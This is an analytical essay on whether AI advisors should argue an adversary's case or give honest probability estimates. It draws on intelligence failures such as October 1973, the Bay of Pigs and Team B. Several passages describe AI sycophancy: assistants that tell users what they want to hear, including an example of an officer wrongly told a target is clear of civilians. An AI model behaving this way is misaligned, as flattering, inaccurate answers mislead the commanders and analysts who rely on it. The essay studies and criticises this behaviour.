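# Should an AI Advisor Argue the Adversary's Perspective to the Side It Serves?

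## Mirror-imaging, groupthink and the methods meant to correct them

Governments, armies and companies employ advisors to judge what a rival will do next. These advisors tend to assume that the rival reasons as they do, and to settle on a shared view and stop examining it. Since the 1970s intelligence services have tried to correct both mistakes, often by assigning someone to argue the opposing case. Leaders and analysts now take the same kind of question to AI models, so designers must decide whether an AI advisor should argue the adversary's perspective to the side it serves. Some would build it to do so, while others want it to give its own honest estimate instead. Sceptics of both approaches reply that neither will matter unless the decision-maker listens.

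The two mistakes have different causes, and a remedy for one can leave the other untouched.

### How mirror-imaging arises

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that the people one studies think, value and calculate as one does. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), the standard account, written for CIA analysts, describes it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who does not know how the other side will act assumes that it will act as the United States would in its place. A typical example is a thought that begins "if I were running the Indian Government".

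Intelligence analysts usually have incomplete information, and the easiest way to fill the gaps is with their own logic. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts dismissed it because they believed South Africa had no enemy against whom it could use such a weapon effectively. Heuer notes that the people who knew least about the country were especially prone to this reasoning. He argues that a judgment must rest on how the other country sees its own interest. When nobody can find that out, mirror-imaging may be all the analyst has, but it deserves little confidence.

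Experts object to the charge of mirror-imaging, and Jack Davis, who practised and taught analysis at the CIA for decades, partly agreed with them in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. The analysts who misjudged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had spent years studying how Soviet leaders behave. But Davis thought that a psychological drive for coherence led them to fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever would make sense to an American-trained rationalist. In his examples, the leader was weighing a danger that the analysts had not considered. The CIA later learned that Khrushchev thought refusing his generals was riskier to his hold on power than defying American warnings. Saddam Hussein left it unclear in 2002 whether he had weapons of mass destruction because he feared Iran's learning that he had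 none more than he feared what the United States would conclude.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973. Israel had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967, and both countries wanted their land back. Analysts wrote in that day's issue of the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1973) that neither side appeared "bent on initiating hostilities".

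They reasoned that war would almost certainly destroy President Anwar Sadat's efforts to revive Egypt's economy. It would also conflict with his attempt to build a united Arab political front that included the less militant, oil-rich states. They concluded that an attack therefore made "little sense" for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad.

Everything on this list is a drawback of going to war. The analysts left out the drawbacks of staying at peace and anything Egypt might gain from a war it lost on the battlefield. In *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2012), the CIA historian Matthew Penney writes that an attack that was irrational on purely military grounds may still have served a political purpose for Sadat and Assad, because it could win back Arab standing or draw outside powers into pushing for a settlement on better terms. Davis writes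 that Sadat was convinced he would lose power if he did not risk a war in the hope of restarting negotiations over Sinai. Given these two considerations, an attack makes a good deal of sense. Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State at the time, came to the same diagnosis. Harold Ford's chapter in the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) quotes him as writing that the American "definition of rationality" did not take seriously the idea of starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect.

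The analysts misjudged Egypt's means as well as its goals. They assumed that Egypt would need several years to rebuild its air force before it could fight. Sadat planned to fight without a rebuilt air force, using Soviet surface-to-air missiles to hold off Israeli aircraft. According to Davis, the Egyptian government had deliberately encouraged the analysts' assumption, so they were not wholly to blame.

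Analysts had ruled out the motive, so they needed another explanation for the large manoeuvres Egypt was holding near the Suez Canal. The CIA bulletin noted that Egypt usually held such exercises in spring and autumn, but that this one was more realistic, with troop movements and a larger call-up of reservists. The analysts gave more weight to the precedent than to these differences. Egypt was using the exercise as cover, a method its planners took from Soviet doctrine.

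Syria was massing forces opposite the Golan. The bulletin attributed this to fear, because Syria had recently lost several MiG-21 fighters to the Israeli air force and seemed to be preparing for another attack. But an intelligence report of 29 September, quoted by Penney, had described a Syrian plan, obtained from a human source inside Syria, to attack with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front. The report said brigade commanders already had their orders. When the CIA released the papers, New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that analysts had disregarded such evidence because they found war too implausible.

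The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was flying its civilians home, and about 1,000 dependents had left Egypt by 5 October. The bulletin listed two possible reasons, fear of war and worsening relations between Moscow and Cairo. The second had a precedent, since Sadat had expelled some 15,000 Soviet advisors in 1972. According to a memorandum from the morning of the attack, the intelligence services leaned towards the view that Egypt and Syria were expelling the remaining advisors. A report that the CIA (1973) issued later that day, after the fighting had begun, dated Moscow's evacuation order to 3 October and included the statement that the Soviet government undoubtedly knew of Egyptian preparations for an attack.

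None of these readings was foolish on its own, since Sadat had threatened war repeatedly for two years and nothing had happened. But one assumption about what he wanted determined all three. Heuer reports a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks that intelligence services failed to foresee. Whenever specific signs of attack conflicted with a strategic assumption, the assumption prevailed, and nobody re-examined it as the contrary signs accumulated. Ten years after the war, a supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts told Davis that his people had decided not to panic until they saw X, then not to sound the alarm until they saw Y, then not to get ahead of the Israelis until they saw Z, by which time the war had begun.

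The mirror-imaging explanation faces a serious objection. Rezk (2017), in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, went through declassified British and American papers and found that analysts had understood Sadat rather well. Two years before the war, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote that he might resume limited military action in the hope of getting the United States to put pressure on Israel. In May 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that he was close to concluding that only limited hostilities could break the deadlock. A formal American estimate of the same month included a judgment missing from the October bulletin: any Egyptian attack would come "in spite of the military consequences" and not because Egypt expected to gain anything on the battlefield.

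Rezk argues that the analysts' error was to underestimate Egypt's strength. She uses a formula from the historian Avi Shlaim, in which perceived threat equals estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. If estimated capability is close to zero, so is the perceived threat, however high the estimated intent. Analysts rated Egypt's capability very low. According to the May estimate, Egypt could raid Sinai but could not seize and hold any of it. Such judgments drew on the memory of 1967 and a good deal of contempt. A 1971 CIA handbook described the Arab soldier as lacking "the necessary physical and cultural qualities" for effective service.

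Rezk's evidence refutes the claim that nobody in Washington or London could imagine Sadat's reasons. It is weaker evidence against the charge made about the October bulletin, whose arguments concern Sadat's interests in his economy and his Arab front but omit the diplomatic deadlock that American analysts had identified in May. Most likely, a low opinion of Egypt's army made a war look unwinnable, and analysts then relied on their own view of what an unwinnable war could achieve. The second error is mirror-imaging, while the first is close to its opposite, a belief that the other side is different and worse. Anyone presenting the adversary's case, meaning the situation and the best course of action as the adversary would see them, therefore has to judge correctly what the adversary can do as well as what it wants.

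### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave groupthink its technical meaning in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He used the term for cases where members of a cohesive group want to agree more than they want to appraise the alternatives realistically. Members hold back doubts, take one another's silence for consent and pressure anyone who objects. Janis thought the risk was greatest when a close-knit group works under stress, is cut off from outside experts and has a leader who makes a preference known early. The group then considers few options, does not reconsider those it has rejected and makes no plan for failure.

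His leading example was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy's government landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. The plan depended on several assumptions that a sceptic could have checked, including that the landing would set off an uprising and that the exiles could retreat to the Escambray Mountains if they failed. A long stretch of swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, put his doubts to Kennedy in writing but said little at the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside and told him not to press the matter because the president had made up his mind.

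Later evidence for the theory has been mixed. Janis picked cases whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find the expected symptoms. Philip Tetlock ran a more neutral test in 1979, scoring the public statements of the officials involved. Those in the groupthink cases did reason in simpler terms and speak more warmly of their own side but, contrary to Janis's theory, they did not speak more harshly of their opponents. In a 1977 laboratory experiment, Matie Flowers found that groups whose leader pushed a view early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, while group cohesion made no clear difference. Tetlock and several colleagues studied historical accounts of government decisions in 1992 and similarly found that faulty procedures and structure predicted the rush to agreement, while cohesion and stress did not. Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs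 in 1998 using newly available records and concluded that Kennedy's political calculations explained the decision better than a craving for unanimity did.

So the part of the theory about leaders and procedures has held up reasonably well, but the part about cohesion, which Janis considered central, has not. In the essay that Bruce reprinted, Davis observes that critics rely heavily on groupthink to explain intelligence failures, but that the failures he knew seldom involved a small, like-minded group. At least a thousand intelligence professionals contributed in some way to the mistaken 1962 judgment that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. Many of the analysts in such disputes loved to argue.

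Davis instead saw deference and attrition. Senior people acted as if they owned the accepted picture of a country, and colleagues asked for small changes until nothing new remained. In 1989, some months before the fall of the Berlin Wall, a CIA analyst drafted a paper arguing that German reunification was a live issue. Each reviewer corrected a few overstatements and misinterpretations, and a senior reviewer then removed almost all of the argument from the key judgments. Similarly, in the autumn of 1973, the chairman of the committee responsible for warnings was ready two weeks in a row to raise the alarm about the Middle East, but both times he deferred to the regional experts. This is not quite what Janis described, but it has the same effect on the decision-maker, who receives a consensus view (the judgment that the group or its leaders currently hold) without the doubts that people had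 about it.

### Three tasks that people confuse

Intelligence services responded to these failures partly with structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures that open an analyst's assumptions and alternatives to inspection. In one that Heuer recommends, the analyst supposes that an unexpected event has already happened and explains how it came about, instead of asking whether it might happen. An analyst in September 1973 who started by supposing that an Egyptian army was on the east bank of the Suez Canal would next have asked what Sadat had hoped to get by putting it there. The procedure prompts that question, but the analyst still has to work out Sadat's answer and may attribute American reasoning to him.

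That is why the services also assign people roles, though the terms for these roles are used loosely. Heuer defines a devil's advocate as someone who defends a minority view, whether or not they agree with it. His example is staff at an American facility overseas who are told to think like terrorists and plan an attack on it. Those staff have a different job, which is to reason as the adversary, and they might well conclude that the existing defences are sound.

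| Task | What the speaker does | Must the speaker believe it? | Mistake it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Reasons and plans as the adversary would, from the adversary's goals, beliefs and constraints | No | Mirror-imaging |
| Devil's advocate | Builds the best case against the consensus view | No | Groupthink |
| Authentic dissent | States an opposing view that the speaker holds | Yes | Groupthink |

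(In computing, "red team" usually means people who test a system's security by attacking it. The sense here is the older military one.)

October 1973 shows how much the tasks differ. A red team would have argued the adversary's case, starting from Sadat's position. Egypt had lost Sinai, diplomacy had stalled, there was unrest in his army, and new American aircraft were on their way to Israel. Arguing that case is hard because mirror-imaging also begins with the thought "if I were Sadat." For this reason, Heuer insists that imagining another leader's reaction does not count as role playing. The players have to act the part, against others who act theirs, though he found that one invented intelligence report and a single day were enough for a useful game.

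A devil's advocate would have challenged the judgment that war was unlikely by asking why Egypt had called up more reservists than in earlier exercises, why brigade commanders in a defensive deployment held orders for an assault, and why Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria in the same week. An analyst could have asked all of this without considering Sadat's motives. Davis describes such exercises as "argument for argument's sake" and says that their main audience is other analysts, who usually keep their original judgment after a second look. Sometimes they change how confident they are, or what information they ask for.

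Some people sincerely dissented before the 1973 war, but their warnings had no effect. Colonel John Davies, who ran the Middle East desk on the staff of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, was convinced by the spring of 1973 that Egyptian stockpiles along the canal meant war. Davies told Rezk that a senior officer tore his draft "to shreds". He wrote another warning in the first days of October, but on the Friday a duty clerk decided it could wait until Monday, and the war began on the Saturday. In Washington, an intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, briefed the CIA on 4 October and met with scepticism, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. Their disagreement carried information that an assigned critic's does not, because they had looked at the evidence and come to believe the opposite.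 A manager can't order that kind of dissent, since it depends on someone already disagreeing and being willing to say so.

An advisor can do one of these jobs well and leave the others undone. A red team playing Sadat in March 1973 might have decided that he still had diplomatic options, as the CIA's own Middle East analysts thought that month, and the group would have become surer of its consensus. If a devil's advocate had won the argument in October on reservists and tank divisions alone, the analysts would have expected a war. But if they were still mirror-imaging, they would have expected Egypt to seek military victory, and they could have misread its limited crossing of the canal, which had a political purpose, as a failed attempt at something larger.

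Janis's remedies for groupthink included a devil's advocate at meetings and, separately, a session on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions when a rival was involved. The institutions that drew lessons from the 1973 war were more interested in the devil's advocate. American officials debated until 1975 whether to make the role permanent, and Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit.

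A decision-maker cannot learn from either assigned role what the speaker thinks will happen. To convey that, the advisor has to give its own estimate of the most likely outcome, with a probability. The estimate may agree with the consensus or depart from it. A listener who mistakes an assigned case for an estimate will give it the wrong weight.

An AI advisor can also make doubts disappear through what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's apparent views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. Unlike in groupthink, the agreement comes from the advisor rather than from members of a group, so a leader who consults the model alone can still hear only agreement.

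## The case for an AI advisor that argues the other side

People who want an AI advisor to argue the other side reason that, because a model agrees with its user by default, someone has to build it to object. They think a model built that way could raise objections in meetings where people keep quiet. Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired lieutenant colonels at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, made such a proposal in April 2026.

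### A "Chief Skeptic" for commanders

*The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls for a model that acts as a "Chief Skeptic" instead of a compliant assistant. The model would make a commander consider other explanations of the evidence, using Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. In this technique, an analyst lists several explanations, checks every piece of evidence against each, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it.

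In October 1973, Egypt's manoeuvres near the Suez Canal fitted both a routine exercise and an attack, so they could not help an analyst tell which it was. The departure of Soviet families fitted an attack much better than an exercise, but it also fitted a quarrel between Cairo and Moscow, so an analyst needs to list more than two explanations.

The Chief Skeptic would also reject vague words about likelihood. When a staff officer says success is likely, a part of the system that Woolley and McConnell call a "calibration governor" would ask for a percentage. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Vague words can hide serious disagreement. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the Cuban landing had a "fair chance", and the officer who wrote the phrase later said he meant odds of about three to one against.

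Most of this is what a devil's advocate does. The system would ask for data, alternatives and odds, all of which help against groupthink. Woolley and McConnell's closest example to a red team is about Kodak, which invented a digital camera in 1975 and held it back to protect its film business. They imagine an AI system that simulates a competitor launching such a camera and models the collapse in film revenue.

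Comparing hypotheses may not eliminate mirror-imaging, because analysts can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of. Woolley and McConnell believe that their system would have refuted the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction by forcing policymakers to consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. A bluff looks much more plausible to someone who already knows that he feared Iran. An advisor that argued the adversary's case could supply that missing motive, so the Chief Skeptic would also need to act as a red team.

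### The worry about agreeable assistants

The proposal is more attractive if ordinary AI assistants make commanders' judgment worse. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that sycophantic assistants do this by strengthening their users' existing biases in the short term and leading the whole organisation to trust the system too much in the long term. This excess trust presumably develops because people who keep hearing that they are right see little reason to check.

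The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) summarizes an article by Kwik, a researcher in international law at the institute, which is in the Netherlands. In one example, an assistant tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. Models make this kind of error because they learn from human writing, which tends to be affirming, and because the people who rate their answers during training give higher marks to those that match their own beliefs.

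Kwik offers both harms as theory, but there is some evidence from ordinary users. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

Kwik proposes changes to the design of models, the training of users and the procedures around them, and thinks that design alone can never solve the problem. One design change is to penalise a model during training for agreeing with a user who is wrong, but a model trained this way would still agree with a user who is right. Kwik's argument therefore supports requiring an advisor not to flatter, which is a weaker requirement than arguing the other side.

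China's armed forces received the same warning on 9 June 2026, when their newspaper, *PLA Daily*, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat", as reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). According to the article, models that cater to their users could endorse choices commanders had already made, distort assessments and ignore alternatives, making strategic and battlefield miscalculations more likely.

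*PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's forces, and prints nothing without official authorisation. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, points out that its articles therefore show what the institution is willing to endorse, not what officers privately think. Lim also found that the paper published 153 articles in 2025 with the message that human commanders must keep the final decision, up from 45 in 2018. The sycophancy warning fits that campaign and may partly be a defence of the commanders' standing.

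Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval commander, makes a similar argument about India's forces in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, proposing "Dissent Mode" runs in which the AI argues against a commander's preferred course of action. If officers in three rival militaries worry about the same failure, it is probably not specific to one country's command culture. In a crisis, two governments could each be consulting an assistant that confirms what they already believe about each other.

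### What dissent costs a person

The arguments so far support more dissent, which commanders could also get by asking their staff to be more critical. The argument for using a machine is that it can dissent without suffering the consequences that a person would.

Woolley and McConnell write that Kennedy's advisers censored themselves over the Bay of Pigs to keep their standing. In Britain, Colonel Davies did speak up in 1973, and a senior officer tore up his draft. Srivatsan expects AI to make this problem worse, because a command that relies on it will come to see officers who challenge the algorithm as eccentric and those who endorse it as efficient. Arguing the adversary's case may be even riskier for an officer than ordinary criticism, because explaining too persuasively why the enemy feels wronged can seem disloyal or defeatist.

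As a result, leaders hear fewer objections than their staff have. An AI advisor has no promotion or friendships to lose, so it could raise an objection whenever it had one.

An AI advisor would not get tired either. The CIA analyst who wrote about German reunification in 1989 lost the argument through a long series of small corrections. An AI advisor could show the original argument alongside each new draft for as long as the review went on.

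A model can also play the adversary in minutes and do so again when new reports arrive, whereas Heuer's simple role-playing game took a day and several people.

An AI advisor could also raise other people's objections anonymously. A junior analyst could enter a doubt privately, and the system could present it at the meeting among its own objections, so the leader would judge the point without knowing whose it was. However, anyone who could read the system's logs could identify the analyst, and in a staff of five, the subject alone might reveal who raised it.

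If these claims hold, an organisation can have dissent without depending on anyone's courage. But training can also penalise a machine for dissent. If raters mark down disagreement, the model will learn to avoid it, as an ambitious officer might. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep customers happy. An AI advisor will dissent freely only if its developer has deliberately trained it to and its user leaves that behaviour switched on.

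The people who supply an AI advisor's information also have careers to protect. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed so many senior officers that only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission are filled. Lim argues that if frightened officers report only what their superiors want to hear, AI systems that use those reports will inherit the distortion. An AI advisor cannot question a unit's readiness if everyone who knew about the problem left it out of the reports. The danger is greatest for tools that use readiness reports, logistics data and personnel records, and much smaller for those that rely on sensors. Lim searched about 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles and found none that connected the pressure to misreport with the quality of the data that military AI depends on.

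### Precedents in American intelligence

American intelligence agencies have tried to make dissent part of somebody's job. After the 1973 war, William Colby, the CIA's director, asked for an automatic challenge to the consensus view, but his request had no lasting result. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, then the director, ordered a "red cell" to think unconventionally about the whole range of intelligence questions, and the CIA Red Cell was at work within days. Its memoranda were meant to provoke thought rather than to be authoritative. One of them, written just before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, considered what might happen if Saddam Hussein accepted exile.

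In the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, Congress required alternative analysis of the information and conclusions in intelligence agencies' reports. The act said this was commonly called "red team analysis", which conflates the jobs of the devil's advocate and the red team. In 2005 the commission that investigated the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons asked for contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome".

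The director's office (ODNI) turned the law into working rules in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. It replaced the text in 2015 and has amended it since, most recently in June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *IC Analytic Standards*. Under the directive (ODNI, *Analytic Standards*, 2015), analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would have large effects. They should also name the signs that would make an alternative more or less likely.

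The directive ties words about probability to numbers, much as a calibration governor would:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Under these rules, the analysts who wrote on 6 October 1973 that neither side seemed bent on war would have had to choose one of these terms. They should also have discussed the possibility of an attack and listed the signs that would point to one.

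ODNI also tries to make dissent safer. Analysts who think a report is biased or politicised can take their concern to an ombuds, an independent official who handles it confidentially so that they can speak "without fear of reprisal". Those who work for other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. ODNI also surveys thousands of analysts and managers in confidence every year. These protections suggest that honest analysts have some reason to fear speaking up, which supports the first step of the argument for a machine.

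The CIA's Red Cell and Intelligence Community Directive 203 give only limited support to the conclusion that an AI advisor should argue the other side. The Red Cell is a fair model for an AI system that argues a case without vouching for it. But Directive 203 calls for a clear main judgment presented alongside the alternatives, and an advisor that argued only the other side would not meet that standard. The Red Cell's existence also doesn't prove that it worked. It had been running for a year when US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

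### What free dissent is worth

People's reluctance to object makes the objections they do raise stronger evidence of a problem. In an invented example, a commander thinks there is a 20% chance that a plan is badly flawed. A staff officer who dislikes making trouble objects to 30% of badly flawed plans and 3% of sound ones. An objection is therefore ten times as likely if the plan is badly flawed, so it raises the commander's odds of a bad flaw from 1:4 to 10:4, or a probability of about 71%. If the officer says nothing, the probability falls only to about 15%.

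Now suppose an AI advisor objects to every plan. It is as likely to object to a sound plan as to a flawed one, so the mere fact that it objected should leave the commander's estimate at 20%.

The officer's dissent is very valuable, but in this example the commander gets it for fewer than a third of the flawed plans. The machine's dissent is always available, and its value lies entirely in the reasons it gives. Some reasons are easy to check. If an AI advisor had pointed out in 1961 that a swamp lay between the landing beach and the Escambray Mountains, anyone could have confirmed it on a map. A claim that Sadat would rather lose a war than accept the stalemate is much harder to check, so the listener has to rely partly on the speaker's judgment. An advisor that argues whatever case it has been given offers none. The adversary's case consists largely of claims like the one about Sadat, so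 an AI's dissent is weakest in the task for which an AI red team would be most useful.

A commander who expects an objection every time may also stop reading the reasons for it. Srivatsan believes that something similar happened in the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026. By this account, AI planning tools did generate scenarios in which Iran escalated against the Gulf's economy, but labelled them "low confidence" and left them in annexes. Outsiders cannot inspect those tools, so the account is hard to verify. If it is right, generating more dissent would mainly have added material to the annexes. Srivatsan proposes that a Red Cell Officer, with authority to bypass the normal chain of command, certify that the dissent has been considered, but the last step would then depend again on a person with a career to protect.

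Commanders might also make the opposite mistake and defer to the AI too readily, abandoning a sound plan because the AI worded its objection well. Washington Technology cites Wharton business school researchers who found that people rely on an AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong.

### Illustrations without a trial

Woolley and McConnell report no trial of a Chief Skeptic. Researchers have tested simpler AI devil's advocates on groups of volunteers, but their essay relies on famous failures, such as the Bay of Pigs, the Iraq War and the Challenger disaster. For several of these, Woolley and McConnell describe what the machine would have asked or argued and assume it would have changed the decision.

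Challenger is a poor example for their purpose. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986 after rubber O-ring seals failed in cold weather. Woolley and McConnell think the launch would have become "nearly indefensible" if the system had required a calculated probability of disaster. But engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against the launch the evening before, and their managers overruled them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA already had estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle, which ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the system had required a probability from the managers, they could have entered 1 in 100,000.

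Like Janis, the two authors picked cases they knew had ended badly. A Chief Skeptic would also have found many objections to the Normandy landings of 1944, which succeeded. To judge whether such a system helps, we would need to know how many good plans it delays or stops, as well as how many bad ones.

Woolley and McConnell themselves end by asking for a model that knows "how, when, and why to disagree", which rules out an advisor that objects to everything. To know when to disagree, an advisor would first have to work out whether the plan was likely to succeed, and a commander could reasonably ask for that answer directly.

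## The case for an honest estimate instead of an assigned role

A commander who asks whether a plan will work usually wants to know what the advisor believes and how sure it is. Some people therefore think an AI advisor should give its own estimate, with a probability and reasons, and never argue a side just because it was assigned that side. If the advisor thinks the consensus view is right, it should say so.

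A commander can weigh a probability against costs, but even an eloquent speech in Sadat's voice would not provide that probability. Suppose calling up the reserves costs 1 unit and facing an attack without them costs 20. Calling them up is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 20, or 5%. An advisor who puts the chance at 10% thinks an attack is very unlikely but has still given the commander a good reason to mobilise.

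Estimates can also earn a track record. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. An advisor who gave a 10% chance of war before a war broke out would score 0.81, and one who gave 60% would score 0.16. If an advisor believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, its expected score is

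*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the advisor does best on average by reporting what it believes. A developer could train a model on that score. Nobody can score an assigned case this way, because the speaker never claimed it was likely.

Senior American intelligence officers had a similar preference for real judgments over artificial ones in the 1970s.

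### The American debate of 1973–75

William Colby had been the CIA's director for about a month when the October war began. Three weeks into the war, he wrote to Kissinger asking for an automatic challenge to consensus. He also told his staff to stop managers from burying serious disagreements and to consider using devil's advocates, adversary procedures and games. According to a note on the staff's first recommendations, everyone would want a challenge mechanism and then quarrel over the details.

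In January 1974, General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the intelligence agencies, had one of his staff act as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the government. He then asked how to make the role permanent. He suggested that an advocate could search earlier papers on a subject for weak points. He also proposed adding an invented dissent, "clearly labeled as an artificial position", in an annex to estimates that agencies approved unanimously year after year. By November the staff had tried an advocate three times, once on a paper about Soviet policy towards détente, the easing of tension with the West.

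That month the staff completed a formal proposal, based mostly on interviews with current and former heads of the analytic offices. Most of them opposed a separate, permanent institution for preparing contrary views. They wanted analysts and their supervisors to question each judgment as they drafted it. The staff still listed options, from an occasional outside challenger to an office as large as the whole corps of national intelligence officers, who oversaw the government's main estimates. The staff noticed that managers preferred the options least likely to change anything.

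Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise in February 1975. The national intelligence officers would make sure that papers represented minority views properly. Their chief could also appoint a devil's advocate, but normally only for an interagency paper that met at least one of three conditions:

- it was unusually important to American interests and policies;
- its judgments were clearly controversial;
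- its estimates, if wrong, would probably have serious adverse effects on American policy.

The advocate would be a senior officer who followed the paper from start to finish, sought out other people's dissents, and developed new ones. No known record shows that Colby acted on the plan.

Wilson's rule would probably have covered the American estimate of May 1973 on the chances of war. It would have been harder to apply to a daily bulletin like the one of 6 October, and the managers had complained that many papers were due too soon for anyone to argue the other side. An AI model is fast enough to remove that difficulty, but the managers' other objections need more thought.

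### The managers' objections, applied to AI

One complaint was that a devil's advocate takes more and more extreme positions, partly because everyone in the room knows it is a performance. An AI model has no standing in the room to defend, and its user can restart it with the same instructions. But each of its replies builds on the conversation so far, and a user who keeps asking for a stronger version will generally get one. An AI red team that drifted like this would produce a caricature, such as a Sadat who wanted war whatever the consequences, when the October analysts needed to understand the real Sadat's limited aim.

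George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers, objected to a permanent challenge because, he wrote, majorities are sometimes wrong but it is rash to assume that they always are. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 out of 100 consensus judgments are right, and that a devil's advocate challenges all of them. If it talks the group out of half of the wrong judgments and a tenth of the right ones, it corrects 5 and spoils 9. To correct more judgments than it spoils, it would have to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong judgment as a right one. Human advocates might manage that if they argue badly for positions they find absurd. A capable AI model can write a fluent case for almost any position, so its success may depend less on whether the position is right.

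The comparison changes if some mistakes are much worse than others. If missing an attack does twenty times as much damage as a false alarm, correcting five missed attacks prevents far more damage than nine false alarms cause. Wilson's third condition allows for this, and Carver himself accepted that papers needed special care when an error could be disastrous or when nearly everyone agreed.

The managers also asked what a policymaker should do with an artificial view. One national intelligence officer wondered whether they would simply be asking policymakers to worry about it, with no grounds for thinking it correct. Carver feared it would confuse policymakers. I think this objection is stronger for AI than for human advocates, because colleagues who know a human advocate can often guess what that person really thinks. An AI model may write the assigned case and its own estimate in the same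 confident prose, and an aide can paste either into a briefing without the instruction that produced it.

Richard Shryock, whose division had written the proposal, instead wanted the challenge mainly to help the analysts, who had preconceptions, reinforced one another's views and were immersed in the latest reports. If the challenge stays among analysts, policymakers do not have to decide how much weight to give it. Shryock's ideal challenger would not share the experts' preconceptions, would not be committed to their consensus and would not read "every scrap of current intelligence". Such a person would be valuable mainly for their different perspective, and much less for their knowledge.

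Shryock's point weakens the case for relying only on an honest estimate. An AI advisor that has learned from the same books and reports as the analysts may honestly make the same mistake. In October 1973, it could have read the files, noted that Egypt held exercises every autumn, and given a low probability of war. The analysts might then have mistaken its estimate for independent confirmation of their own. Telling the model to reason from Sadat's position would at least have made it start from different premises, though not necessarily the right ones.

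An analyst can also change the perspective without assigning the model a side. The analyst could ask the model for its own estimate before showing it the draft, or leave out the most recent reports and see whether the answer changes. Both methods would preserve some of the distance Shryock wanted. They would not remove assumptions the model absorbed in training, and leaving out recent reports might discard the best evidence of an attack.

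### Team A and Team B

The next large American experiment in challenging intelligence analysis began with a request in August 1975 that had little to do with Colby's plan. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, feared that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat and asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

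The three exercises covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Each matched a Team A of government analysts already working on the annual estimate with a Team B of outsiders chosen by Bush and a committee of the board. The B teams on air defences and missile accuracy did useful work without publicity. The one on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long polemic against the Team A analysts. Someone soon leaked it, and opponents of détente took it up. Bush was angry, and Heuer later said the name "Team A/Team B" reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

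Pipes's team accused the government's analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence when those leaders actually wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. This was a reasonable question to raise, but the organisers had deliberately picked people who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the existing estimates did. No corresponding team argued that Soviet leaders might be more frightened or cautious than the CIA supposed. The 2005 commission on Iraqi weapons considered this the exercise's flaw, and recommended that contrarian groups should not argue only for a harder line.

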